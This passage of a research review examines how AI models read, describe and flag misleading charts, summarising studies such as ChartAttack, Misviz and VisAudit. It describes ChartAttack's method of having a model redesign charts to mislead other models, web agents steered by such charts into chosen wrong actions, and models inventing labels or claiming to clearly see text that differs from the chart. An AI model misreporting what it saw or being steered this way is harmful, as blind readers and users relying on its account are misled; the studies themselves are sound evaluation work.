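Tonglet and colleagues ran a small test that more closely resembles choosing between "rose" and "rose sharply." They showed 19 models both versions of the home-sales chart and asked how much sales had increased, on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). Neither end of the scale was defined numerically, so there was no correct answer, but a model that based its rating on the data rather than the drawing would rate both charts the same.

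The models gave the two charts significantly different ratings (p = 0.007), as they did with a pair of line charts (p = 0.006). The average gap was similar to the one Lauer and O'Brien had found in people. Misleading bubbles (p = 0.36) and 3D pies (p = 0.49) had no significant effect. Tonglet and colleagues call these results preliminary because they used only one pair of charts for each design.

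The comparison with VisDeception is still informative because truncation had little effect when models could calculate the answer, but changed their ratings when they had to decide what counts as a lot. Newer models may explain part of the difference, since Tonglet and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. But if the difference is real, a model could pass a test of reading truncated charts and still exaggerate when describing them.

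### Larger losses in accuracy

Misleading charts did much more harm when Tonglet and colleagues asked models questions with definite answers. On 143 questions about misleading charts, the models' average accuracy was 26.4%, barely above the 25.6% expected from random guessing. That was 23.8 percentage points lower than on 124 questions about ordinary charts, and the largest drop for any one model was 34.8 points.

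This doesn't mean that the models were guessing, because a model that was always misled by some charts and never by others could get the same average. Results also varied by design. Models did best on charts with misleading annotations (50.5%) and on those with marks out of proportion to their labels (44.4%), where a model that reads the printed values can avoid the error. Accuracy was 28.1% for inverted axes and 25.1% for truncated ones. It was lowest for cherry-picked data (10.5%) and for charts that show values as areas (7.4%). People answered 91.5% of comparable questions about areas correctly, but on dual axes they got only 16.1% right, while models got 35.5%. So a chart that most people read correctly may still mislead a model.

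Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *ChartAttack*, built a system that prompts a language model to redesign an accurate chart so that readers will answer a particular question wrongly. The data stay the same, and the correct answer is still recoverable. They then tested 19 models on the redesigned charts, counting numerical answers as correct if they were within 5% of the true value. Accuracy fell by 4.4 to 26.6 points, depending on the model. In an experiment with 48 people, those who saw misleading charts answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for those who saw faithful ones.

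InternVL-3.5 38B, which reads faithful charts well, lost the most accuracy on misleading ones. Some of the smallest losses came from LLaVA-1.6 models, which got only 28–44% of answers right on faithful charts. A model with few correct answers has few to lose, so a small drop isn't evidence that it resists misleading designs. The Deception Score has a similar weakness, since a model that is already far from the correct option on the faithful chart has less room to get worse.

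| Design | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stacked bars | 41.5 |
| 3D bars | 30.6 |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 |
| Logarithmic axis | 18.8 |
| Marks out of proportion to data | 18.8 |
| Unsuitable line chart | 9.0 |
| Dual axes | 1.4 |

Stacking is probably so damaging because it adds a calculation. If the lower part of a bar reaches 40 and the upper part reaches 70, the upper part stands for 30, but a model that reads its top edge against the axis will report 70. Perspective causes similar trouble by moving the top of a bar away from the matching point on the axis. On charts from two other collections, 3D bars lowered accuracy by 55 and 61 points. These drops don't necessarily conflict with the near-zero scores for 3D pies in VisDeception, because those questions used seven broad options, so a small misreading could still lead to the right answer.

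These losses are probably larger than they would be on a typical set of charts. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues built their test from questions that at least two of three other models had answered correctly on a faithful chart and incorrectly on a misleading one. They acknowledge that this selection could favor designs that are effective at misleading such models.

### What happens with newer models

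Recent models are good at reading ordinary charts. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored above human level on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test but did poorly when asked to identify misleading charts.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested still newer models as web agents, which operate a browser for someone and can act on a misread chart. In each task, the agent had to read a chart on a dashboard, then choose and submit an action on a form, such as prioritizing a region. The two tasks in each of the 140 pairs were identical except for the chart. The thirteen agents completed 77.4% of the tasks with ordinary charts but only 43.2% of those with misleading ones.

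| Agent | Success with ordinary charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% |

The other six were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6. Agents' success on ordinary charts had almost no correlation with their resistance to misleading ones (*r* = −0.07). Li and colleagues measured resistance as, of the tasks an agent completed with the ordinary chart, the share it also completed with the misleading one.

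In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the ordinary chart but failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these, or 89%, it chose the specific wrong action that the chart was designed to encourage. In the rest, it took an irrelevant action or timed out. If the charts had merely confused the agents, their errors would have been more scattered.

This is the strongest evidence that the problem persists in recent models, but it doesn't show which designs still mislead them. Li and colleagues don't break down the results by misleader, and 60 of the 140 pairs use misleading annotations or cherry-picked data instead of a distorted drawing. Only 19 involve axes with unusual directions, and 12 involve unsuitable axis ranges, which include truncation. Claude Opus 4.8 may read every inverted axis correctly and fail on other things. GPT-5.6-SOL and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in any of these studies,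 and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### From chosen answers to written descriptions

Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options or a definite answer, but people who want a chart described don't usually supply options. The test questions require the model to answer about the feature that the design distorts. In a free description, the model might give a few values without mentioning the trend, or say only that sales "changed," and so avoid an error it would have made in the test.

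The test results probably carry over to written descriptions best when a chart has an inverted axis. A summary of a line chart nearly always mentions whether the line rose or fell, so a model that chooses "moderate decrease" when asked a neutral question is likely to write "declined" in a caption.

Results for truncated axes carry over less well, because answer options can define words that captions leave vague. In VisDeception's trend question, a "moderate" increase covers at least 25% but less than 75% of the vertical axis. That definition works for inverted axes, since inverting an axis doesn't change its range. But on a line chart of the home sales, the answer would depend on the range chosen. The rise of 794 homes covers about 4% of an axis from 0 to 18,000, which makes it slight, and 53% of an axis from 15,000 to 16,500, which makes it moderate. A model that describes a rise by how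 much of the axis it covers will pass on the distortion even if it reads every value correctly.

The tests also can't show whether a model would disclose a misleading design. They can detect a misreading, but a model that selects the right option for a chart with a truncated axis might still not mention the axis in a description, whether it accounted for the truncation or simply read the labels.

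Only one of these studies, *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), compared direct questions with free descriptions of the same charts. It tested 250 figures from scientific papers on eight models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 Multimodal, Gemma 3 27B and three versions of Qwen3-VL. The researchers rotated figures, blurred labels and added false claims to captions, but did not distort any axes. Rotation lowered description quality by an average of 19.4 points out of 100. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 89% of the false claims in captions, while Phi-4 Multimodal rejected only 5%.

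In one chart, Oamen and colleagues blurred the label "Academic Funding," and GPT-5.2 reported it as "Customer Support," which appeared nowhere in the figure. When labels were impossible to recover, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem in 8% of cases when asked about the labels directly and in 23% when asked only for a description. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it more often when asked directly (71%) than when asked for a description (59%). Unreadable labels differ from misleading axes, but these results show that direct questions can understate or overstate how often a model would acknowledge a problem in a description.

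## What models include and leave out when describing a chart

A model can read an axis correctly and still not mention it. A chart contains far more facts than a description can hold, so the model has to select a few, which is a separate step from reading them. If a model describes the truncated home-sales chart as "Home sales rose 5.1%," a reader can't tell whether the model misread the start of the axis or read it correctly and left it out. Asking the model where the axis starts can help distinguish the two. If it answers "15,000," it could read the axis, at least when asked about it. In that case, better reading would not necessarily improve the description.

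### A game of telephone

Elavsky and Bearfield asked a follow-up question of this kind at the end of their 2025 exercise. They modeled the exercise on the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next until it returns to the first. The chart, which Elavsky made in 2017, shows the annual losses from five kinds of theft in the United States: $0.34 billion from robbery, $3.8 billion from auto theft, $4.1 billion from burglary, $5.3 billion from larceny and ">19" billion from wage theft by employers. The bars grow downward to suggest loss. Wage theft has a "greater than" sign because $19 billion was the lowest estimate in the source's model and nobody knows the exact figure.

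The exercise had five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model the chart and asked, "can you describe this?"
2. They pasted the description into a new session and asked for a chart based on it.
3. They repeated both steps with the new chart, again in fresh sessions.
4. They told the model that its description did not accurately represent the image, and asked what was missing and why.
5. They asked it to recreate the original design, then to describe the chart for a blind user.

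They ran this with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alone, Claude (Sonnet 4) alone and two mixtures of the models, and published the results for the single-model versions.

Neither model's first description mentioned that the bars grew downward, and ChatGPT called the wage-theft bar "much taller" than the others. When the researchers asked what was missing, ChatGPT listed the downward bars first, so it could read their direction, and its omission looks like a matter of selection. It wrote that it had focused on the data rather than the "visual storytelling," which is plausible, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Claude appears to have misread the bars. It described them as building blocks stacked on top of one another, and in a later conversation it wrote that the wage-theft bar ran off the top of the image.

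The first descriptions kept the "greater than" sign, which ChatGPT wrote as "> $19 billion" and Claude as "over $19 billion." The redrawn charts lost it because a bar has to end at a specific value, and the next descriptions gave $19.10 billion and $19.0 billion. Elavsky had made the chart to draw attention to the lack of data on wage theft, so the sign conveyed much of its point. Claude's second chart also had no value labels on its bars, which probably explains why its last description in the chain rounded robbery up from $0.34 billion to $0.5 billion.

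The silent correction of the typo "EPF" is less consistent in the transcripts than in the paper's main text. ChatGPT's first description repeated "EPF." Claude's gave the right name with the wrong initials, "Economic Policy Institute (EPF)," without noting the mismatch. When the researchers later asked Claude which details it was sure of, it listed the source "FBI, EPI" among the things it could clearly see, although the chart says "EPF."

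The description for a blind user is the clearest case of selection. ChatGPT gave all five values but left out the downward direction of the bars and the red color of the wage-theft bar, even though it had just listed both among the things it should have included. The request was for "non-visual terms," which partly explains the omissions, but it also included an instruction to keep the critical information in mind. Both models defended their omissions by saying it was best practice to keep alt text short, although nobody had asked for alt text.

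Claude's description for a blind user was about as long as its first one, and it added a calculation that wage theft made up "approximately 58%" of the total, which is 19 ÷ (19 + 13.54). Since 19 is a minimum, Claude should have said "at least 58%."

Elavsky and Bearfield present this as a demonstration with one chart, not a controlled experiment. It can't show how often models leave such things out, and newer models may behave differently. The chart also has its values printed on it, so someone who never learned that the bars grew downward would still have the right figures. The researchers worry mainly about readers who cannot check a description ("verification disability") and have no reasonable alternative to trusting it ("compelled reliance").

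### The captions that models learn from

One likely reason for these omissions is that models learn to describe charts partly from captions that people wrote for readers who could see the charts. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their full training data, but researchers have released several collections of charts and captions for training smaller models.

*VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) contains 12,441 bar, line and area charts with two-part captions. A program wrote the L1 part from templates covering the chart's type and title and the names, ranges and scales of its axes. For example, the L1 caption for a chart of coronavirus cases in Japan states that the vertical axis has a linear scale from 0 to 150,000. Crowd workers wrote the other part. They saw the L1 text and were told not to repeat it, so only 11 of the 454 statements (2.4%) that Tang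 and colleagues classified in 230 of the workers' captions were L1.

Tang and colleagues used a program to write the L1 captions because earlier research had found that crowd workers don't describe a chart's structure well enough for blind readers, even with guidelines. Separating L1 from the rest of the caption also let them train models to write either part or both, which is useful for readers with different preferences. But a model that writes only about statistics and trends will leave out the axis by design. Even some L1 captions omit the scale, because the program randomly dropped it for variety. The program's templates also had no place for the effect of an axis, so a model could learn from them to write "a minimum of 15,000" but not that the bars exaggerate the rise.

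In other collections, the amount of L1 content depends on who published the charts. *Chart-to-Text* (Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues, 2022) collected 44,096 charts from Statista, a data company, and the Pew Research Center. About 32% of the sentences in the Statista summaries described visual encodings, compared with 1% in Pew's. This category covers more than axes, so even the 32% doesn't show how many summaries include an axis's starting value.

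*CHARTCAP* (Lim, Ahn and Kim, 2025) suggests that authors leave details out of captions because they assume readers can easily get them from the figure. Captions in three older collections, ArxivCap, ChartSumm and SciCap, average between 35 and 45 words. Lim and colleagues used AI models to write new captions for 565,000 real charts, with a checklist for each chart type. The new captions average 231 words and often give axis ranges.

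They then trained copies of Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, on different captions and measured how much of each chart's text the resulting descriptions preserved. Another model redrew each chart from its description alone, and software compared the words and numbers in the two images. A score of 1 would mean all the text matched.

| Captions used for extra training | Text preserved |
|---|---|
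| None | 0.49 |
| Original captions from three collections | 0.14 |
| ChartSumm captions | 0.20 |
| New, detailed captions | 0.52 |

Training on ordinary captions made the model much worse at preserving the chart's text. This is good evidence that models learn from captions what to omit, although the score covers titles and legends as well as axes, and the sets of captions differed in size. The benefit of detailed captions is less certain, because on charts from VisText, the copy trained on detailed captions preserved slightly less text than the model with no extra training (0.34 against 0.38).

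### Short descriptions and alt text

When Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, models wrote overly short descriptions without a length requirement, so the team asked for at least 150 words. With that requirement, the models, especially the open-source ones, strongly favored L1 content. This suggests that models don't simply ignore how a chart is built. But L1 also includes the title, chart type and colors, so a model can write several L1 sentences without saying where the axis starts.

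People who make charts may consider L1 content worth including. Wang and colleagues obtained 43 usable descriptions from people who had made charts in their benchmark, and these contained a higher proportion of L1 content than the AI-written reference descriptions. These creators also emphasized the advantages of their own methods and gave less attention to other parts of the data, so a description by a chart's creator is not guaranteed to be balanced.

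A short description can be lively but selective. In *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots*, McNutt, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's text with text they had designed for UpSet plots, which show how groups overlap. Their text contained substantially more facts on average, though they caution that a different prompt could easily change how long the model's text is. An expert who worked with them liked some of the model's phrasing and compared one description to alt text on a news website, but worried that the model had "cherry picked certain interesting elements."

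Conventions for alt text add to the pressure to leave out axis details. The W3C advises pairing a short alt text with a longer description. The longer description has room for these details, but a model that writes only the short text will probably use it for the main trend. Lundgard and Satyanarayan recommend that captions for blind readers convey trends and statistics "rather than solely detailing" low-level design. The word "solely" leaves room for a sentence about an axis that changes how the chart looks.

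A program with fixed templates avoids the problem of choosing what to include. *MatplotAlt* (Nylund, Mankoff and Potluri, 2025) presents a tool that writes alt text for charts made with Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. The tool takes the scale and range of each axis directly from the chart's code. Each higher level of detail includes the levels below it, so someone who asks for trends also gets the axes. The tool can also call a vision-language model, which can add context that a template can't, but Nylund and colleagues warn that the model isn't guaranteed to stick to the requested levels.

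### How often do descriptions mention the axis?

No published study appears to have counted how often models mention an axis's range, scale or gaps when they describe a chart freely. The nearest measure comes from Tang and colleagues, who scored how often captions included a chart's title, axis names and axis scales. Their models scored between 1.69 and 1.82 when given the data table or a structured description of the chart, but only 0.58 to 0.78 when given the image alone. But the score combines all three kinds of fact, and the models had been trained specifically on VisText captions, so the results are weak evidence of what a chatbot in 2026 would include.

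Descriptions that researchers consider good seem to include little about how a chart is constructed. In Wang and colleagues' reference descriptions, which AI models wrote and people corrected, about 7% of statements about bar charts (214 of 3,119) and 9% of statements about line charts concerned construction. The number that mention where an axis starts must be smaller, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

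Researchers could fairly easily count how often a model leaves out a misleading axis by using pairs of charts, one with a misleading axis and one with a faithful axis. They could ask the model for an open-ended description of each chart, record whether it mentioned the axis and its effect, and then ask where the axis started. The last answer would show whether the model had misread the axis or had read it correctly and not mentioned it. The faithful charts would show whether the model mentions every axis or only the ones that matter.

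### Supported numbers and outside knowledge

When models leave out how a chart is drawn, they often use the space for context from outside it. Eliza and Rahman (2026), in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, studied where the claims in such descriptions come from. They gave 102 charts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout under four conditions:

- the image plus whatever accompanied it, such as a data table, caption or alt text
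- the accompanying material without the image
- the image alone
- the image alone, with a note that other material existed but had been withheld

The models wrote 1,224 descriptions and had to label each claim as "direct" (supported by their input), "derived" (worked out from it) or "speculative" (drawn from general knowledge).

The prompt told the models not to describe visual appearance, including colors and bar heights, because a blind user "does not need to know the bars are blue." This convention is reasonable for the color of ordinary bars, but a description of the truncated home-sales chart has to mention the heights to explain why sales seem to have more than doubled. The prompt ruled out that explanation, so the study can't show how often the models would have described the chart's appearance on their own.

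The prompt also asked for a section on the data's real-world significance, and the models labeled 73.9% of the claims there as speculative, compared with 13.8% in the section that introduced the chart. A speculative claim may be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the chart, which is a problem if the description presents it in the same tone as the data. Nobody checked the models' labels, so the true share could be higher or lower.

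When told that material was missing, all three models rated their evidence as more complete, and they did not become consistently more cautious. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 1.83 to 2.86 on a scale of 0 to 5, though the image was the same. The prompt containing the note about missing material was also worded differently, which may account for some of the change.

Eliza and Rahman also checked the numbers in claims labeled "direct," using the 76 charts for which they had machine-readable reference data. Of 4,210 numbers, 3,264 (77.5%) matched the reference data. The rate was about 79–80% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and 71% for Llama. Giving the models the accompanying material as well as the image raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama, but did not clearly change it for Gemini.

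A claim can be false even if every number in it matches the data. "Home sales fell from 16,303 in 2015 to 15,509 in 2016" would score two matches out of two, but it reverses the years and the trend. The check was also lenient with small values. It counted a number as a match if it was within 0.5 or within 2% of a reference value, whichever was larger, so a claim that robbery cost $0.8 billion would match the true figure of $0.34 billion.

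An unmatched number is not always an error. On a scatter plot of penguins, two models reported 342 birds, while the source table had 344 rows. The models were right about the chart, which left out two penguins with missing measurements. Correct calculations can also go unmatched, because the prompt allowed "direct" claims to include simple arithmetic. The "5.1%" in a description of the home sales would count as unmatched if the reference table listed only the years and the sales.

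The check also doesn't cover the words around the numbers. "Home sales soared from 15,509 to 16,303" would get a perfect score. If the model added that the axis starts at 15,000, its score would fall, because 15,000 isn't in the data table used for the check.

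## Whether models recognise a misleading chart when asked

Even a model that correctly reads where an axis starts may not recognise that the axis distorts the chart. A better prompt could get a model to report a distortion it recognises, but could not help a model that lacks the ability to recognise it. Researchers have tested this ability by showing models charts and asking whether each one is misleading.

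A useful test includes both misleading charts and sound charts, meaning charts without misleaders. Without the sound charts, the test couldn't distinguish a model that recognises misleading charts from one that flags every chart. The detection rate is the share of misleading charts that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound charts that it flags.

### Early tests with different amounts of guidance

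In *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, Lo and Qu (2024) tested ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini Pro and LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model. They first showed each model 15 misleading charts from the internet and 12 sound ones, and asked, "Does this chart depict data truthfully or misleadingly?" All four models flagged all 15 misleading charts, but ChatGPT also flagged 9 of the 12 sound ones, Copilot and LLaVA-NeXT flagged 11 each, and Gemini flagged all 12. ChatGPT mentioned the actual problem in only 7 of the 15 misleading charts.

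A longer prompt asked the models factual questions, such as whether the axis started at zero, and then gave them a list of guidelines to check. ChatGPT now named the right problem for 14 of the 15 misleading charts. It was no better at recognising sound charts, though, and still flagged 9 of the 12 as misleading.

A second experiment used 30 misleading charts and the same 12 sound ones, and the models rated each problem as major, minor or uncertain. Lo and Qu counted a chart as flagged only if the model reported a major problem. Given a plain checklist, ChatGPT flagged 25 of the misleading charts and 6 of the sound ones. When the researchers added factual questions and spread the prompt over three messages, it flagged only 16 misleading charts and 1 sound one. Yet its lists included the right problem for 26 of the 30 misleading charts, so in at least ten cases it listed the problem without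 rating it as major. A model that rates a truncated axis as minor might well leave it out of a short description.

*Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?* (Alexander, Nanda et al., 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on charts from social media posts. Each prompt named one misleader, and the model rated its certainty that the chart contained that misleader from 0 to 100. The researchers scored these ratings by AUC, the probability that a random chart with the misleader gets a higher rating than a random chart without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

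Adding a definition of the misleader to the prompt raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.724 to 0.821. Adding three examples as well lowered it to 0.752, perhaps because the extra length was distracting. In one case, GPT-4V mistook an example for the chart it was supposed to judge.

Truncated axes remained hard to recognise with every prompt. The three models scored between 0.46 and 0.73, even though the prompt specified which problem to look for. GPT-4o scored 0.97 on dual axes, perhaps because a second scale is visible at a glance, whereas spotting a truncated axis requires reading its lowest label.

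### Detecting and naming misleaders in real charts

The 2024 tests covered old models, and Lo and Qu's used few charts. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misviz, a larger benchmark of 2,604 real charts, about 69% of which have at least one of 12 misleaders. The misleading charts come from an earlier research collection, a website that mocks bad charts and the Reddit forum r/dataisugly, and the sound ones come from r/dataisbeautiful. The prompt given to the models defines all 12 misleaders.

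The table shows four of the nine models that Tonglet and colleagues tested. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged | Misleading charts with exactly the right misleaders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 90.1% | about 31% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | about 39% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.5% | about 59% | 26.5% |
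| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 95.9% | about 76% | 4.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL 32B had the highest detection rate in the table but was almost unable to explain why the charts it flagged were misleading. Its overall accuracy was 73.7%, compared with about 69% for a program that called every chart misleading. The OpenAI models did much better, though o3 flagged nearly a third of the sound charts as misleading.

The right-hand column matters most for chart descriptions. A blind reader who is told that a chart is misleading, but not how, has reason to distrust it but can't correct for the problem. A model has to identify the axis as the cause to explain that the 2016 bar on the home-sales chart is too tall. The best model in this test named exactly the right misleaders for only about six in ten misleading charts.

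Some of those errors may be disagreements about labels. If a time axis runs from the latest year to the earliest, both "inverted axis" and "inappropriate item order" fit, but the benchmark may accept only one. People also found the task hard. The annotators of the Reddit charts all held PhDs, but their agreement on misleaders was only moderate, at 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other errors were clearly the model's. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on Misviz. In 14, the model misapplied a definition, for example by reporting dual axes because a chart had several lines. In 10, it misjudged the size of a bar or slice. Only 2 came from misreading an axis. The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-VL 72B to draw a box around the misleading part of a chart, but its boxes overlapped poorly with those people had drawn.

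The choice of sound charts could bias these results in either direction. A forum for attractive charts draws polished work, so a model might sometimes tell the two groups apart by style. But the forum's members also like elaborate designs, which could cause more false alarms than the simple bar charts in a company report.

Tonglet and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that checks an axis for six misleaders, including truncation and inversion. They tested it on artificial charts, giving it the exact position and label of every tick mark. When it flagged a chart, it was right 99.7% of the time, but it missed nearly half of the misleading charts because its rules covered only half of the misleader types. On Misviz, where a separate model had to extract the axis from the image, it found only 20.4% of the misleading charts. A program can easily check whether an axis starts at zero once it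 has the axis data. It is harder to judge whether an axis that doesn't start at zero will mislead anyone, and Misviz doesn't test that directly.

### What the chart shows and what people will think

Misviz labels a chart misleading if its design breaks a rule. CHARTOM, a benchmark that Shubham Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2024, defines misleading charts by their effect on people. Each chart comes with a FACT question about what it shows and a MIND question about whether it would mislead a human reader. The researchers used people's performance on the charts to calibrate the benchmark.

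For the truncated home-sales chart, a FACT question might be how many homes were sold in 2016, and the MIND question would be whether people are likely to get the wrong idea. A model that answers "16,303" and then judges the chart harmless has read the data correctly but failed to anticipate how the bars will look to someone else, which would produce a silent correction. A model that answered both questions correctly and still wrote only "rose 5.1%" would have left out the truncated axis for some other reason, such as a habit of writing short captions.

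The distinction also affects what counts as a false alarm. Uneven time axes and inverted color scales both break a convention, but in Rho and colleagues' experiment only the uneven axes misled most people. A rule-based benchmark would give a model the same score for flagging either.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misleading ChartQA, which covers more misleaders. Its 3,026 examples span 21 types of misleader and 10 types of chart, and each includes the chart's code and data, a multiple-choice question and an explanation. Chen and colleagues tested 24 models on it and found that directing a model's reasoning to particular regions of the chart improved accuracy. As with CHARTOM's FACT questions, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the misleader.

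### Good chart reading and many false alarms

In June 2026, Seto and colleagues showed newer models the Misleading ChartQA charts and asked which misleaders they could find. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, after checking that these models could read ordinary charts.

The reading test had 53 questions about 12 charts. Seto and colleagues adapted it from a standard test for people, with new charts and questions so that the models couldn't rely on memorized answers. Each model answered every question 120 times, with the options in different orders. Gemini got 93.7% right, GPT 91.1% and Claude 79.9%. Gemini and GPT each scored perfectly or clearly beat the human results on 47 questions, and Claude did so on 40.

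The human figures come from the original test, so people and models were not reading the same charts. Claude's score is probably too low, because it often discussed every option and the scoring program then marked the answer wrong. The models also had a few large gaps in their skills. When asked to read a value from a scatter plot, GPT was right 33% of the time and Gemini 7%, compared with 85% for people on the original version. Still, all three models could read most ordinary charts well.

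Seto and colleagues ran the misleader test on 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, which they made by editing the code of misleading charts to remove the problem. In the prompt, they defined 18 misleaders and asked the model to list all that applied, or to return an empty list if none did.

They scored each list with the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A* ∪ *R*|

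*A* is the set of correct misleaders and *R* is the set in the model's response. The numerator counts the misleaders that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts those that appear in either. Suppose the correct answer for a chart is "inappropriate scale range," the benchmark's category for truncated axes. A model that lists only that scores 1. If it adds one wrong misleader, such as "small size," it scores 1/2, and if it adds three, it scores 1/4. A list without the right misleader scores 0. For a corrected chart, an empty list scores 1 and any other list scores 0.

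Claude was the best at naming misleaders despite having the lowest reading score, but the scoring problem makes that comparison uncertain. Seto and colleagues grouped the misleading charts into 57 combinations of misleader and chart type. Claude's median score was a perfect 1 in 21 of these groups and 0 in 20. GPT had a perfect median in 6 groups and Gemini in 2. The three models did not all do well in any group.

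All three models did badly on line charts of cherry-picked data, understandably, since the missing data aren't in the image. Across the models, scores were below average for inappropriate scale ranges and above average for unconventional scale directions, which include inverted axes. But inverted axes caused the largest errors in Mahbub and colleagues' tests, where the questions gave no hint of a problem. The two sets of tests used different models and charts, but the results suggest that a model might report a rising trend as falling when asked about the trend on an inverted chart, yet identify the inversion when asked to look for misleaders.

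The corrected charts show how often the models reported problems that Seto and colleagues had removed or that had never been there:

| Model | False misleaders on 285 corrected charts | Per corrected chart | False misleaders on 2,855 misleading charts | Per misleading chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 250 | 0.88 | 2,291 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 418 | 1.47 | 4,364 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 2.19 | 5,191 | 1.82 |

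Gemini named an average of more than two nonexistent misleaders per corrected chart. Each model named them at similar rates for misleading and corrected charts. Claude's and Gemini's rates were slightly higher for the corrected ones, so a long list of alleged problems did not indicate that a chart was misleading.

These are averages, not the share of charts with a false alarm, because a model can list several misleaders for one chart. Claude listed 250 false misleaders across the 285 corrected charts, so at least 35 charts had none, and probably many more. The totals for GPT and Gemini exceed the number of charts, so every chart could have had at least one.

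### Which false alarms matter

Many of these reports may be differences of opinion. The most common false report overall was "small size," which the prompt defined as text or graphics too small to read easily. Readability depends on the screen, the reader's eyesight and the image resolution. Seto and colleagues suggest that the counts partly measure how subjective each category is. A corrected chart could also have small text that its designers never labeled as a fault, in which case the model's report would be correct even though the answer key counts it as false.

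The prompt may have added to the problem. To show the required format, it included a sample answer that listed "Small Size" and "Cherry Picking." "Small size" was the most common false misleader for GPT and Gemini, and "cherry picking" was for Claude. The models may have copied the sample when they were unsure. Repeating the test with different misleaders in the sample would show how much difference this made.

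Neither explanation covers every case. On corrected charts, the second most common false misleader for Claude and GPT was "deceptive labeling," which refers to labels that contradict the data or make it hard to interpret, although it wasn't in the sample. For Gemini, it was "inappropriate scale range." This error is the most worrying for chart descriptions because the model reported a distorted scale where the researchers had found none.

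The harm depends on what the model gets wrong. Telling a screen-reader user that the labels are small wastes a few seconds, but wrongly telling them that the axis exaggerates a rise may lead them to dismiss a real change, as with the fever chart. A count that treats each of these as one false alarm is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to use. In a better test, people would rate the problems that models report, and the count would include only those that would change a reader's view of the data.

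### Agents that look for flaws and repair them

An AI agent that can act on its own judgment faces a stricter test, because it has to decide whether to change the chart at all. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, October 2026) gave seven agents 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones. Each chart came with its code, the source data and a written summary of what it was supposed to show. The agents could edit the code, run it, look at the new chart and decide when to stop.

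The researchers ran the test in three ways. They told the agents what was wrong, told them only to find and fix the flaws, or mixed in correct charts that needed no changes. They counted a repair as complete if it restored everything the flaw had altered.

| Agent | Complete repairs when told the flaw | Complete repairs when not told | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 64.0% |
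| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 32.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 33.0% |

Claude completed about twice as many repairs when it knew what was wrong as when it had to find the problem itself (first two columns of figures). Even when it knew, it failed on more than a third of the charts, so many of the failures came from difficulty with the repairs. Most flawed charts had two or three flaws, and missing one made a repair incomplete.

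The last column is the closest to a false-alarm test. Qwen either changed the chart or stopped without properly finishing on 28% of the correct charts, and Mistral Large 3 did so on 67%. Allowing more steps didn't solve the problem of needless changes. When Liu and colleagues removed a ten-step limit for Gemma on flawed charts, complete repairs rose only from 39.3% to 39.7%, while the share of charts where it left everything else intact fell from 56.9% to 50.3%.

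*VisAudit* provides only indirect evidence about misleading designs. Most of the flaws it tests are mismatches between the chart and its source, such as a wrong title, swapped labels or a missing series. Its "axis truncation" means that the axis cuts off a data value, not that it starts above zero, so the home-sales chart would pass. The test also gives agents a data table and a written summary of what the chart should show. Removing the table made little difference, but without the summary, Gemma's complete repairs fell from 39.7% to 13.1% and Qwen's from 27.7% to 9.4%. An agent that finds a chart online usually has no independent summary to check it against.

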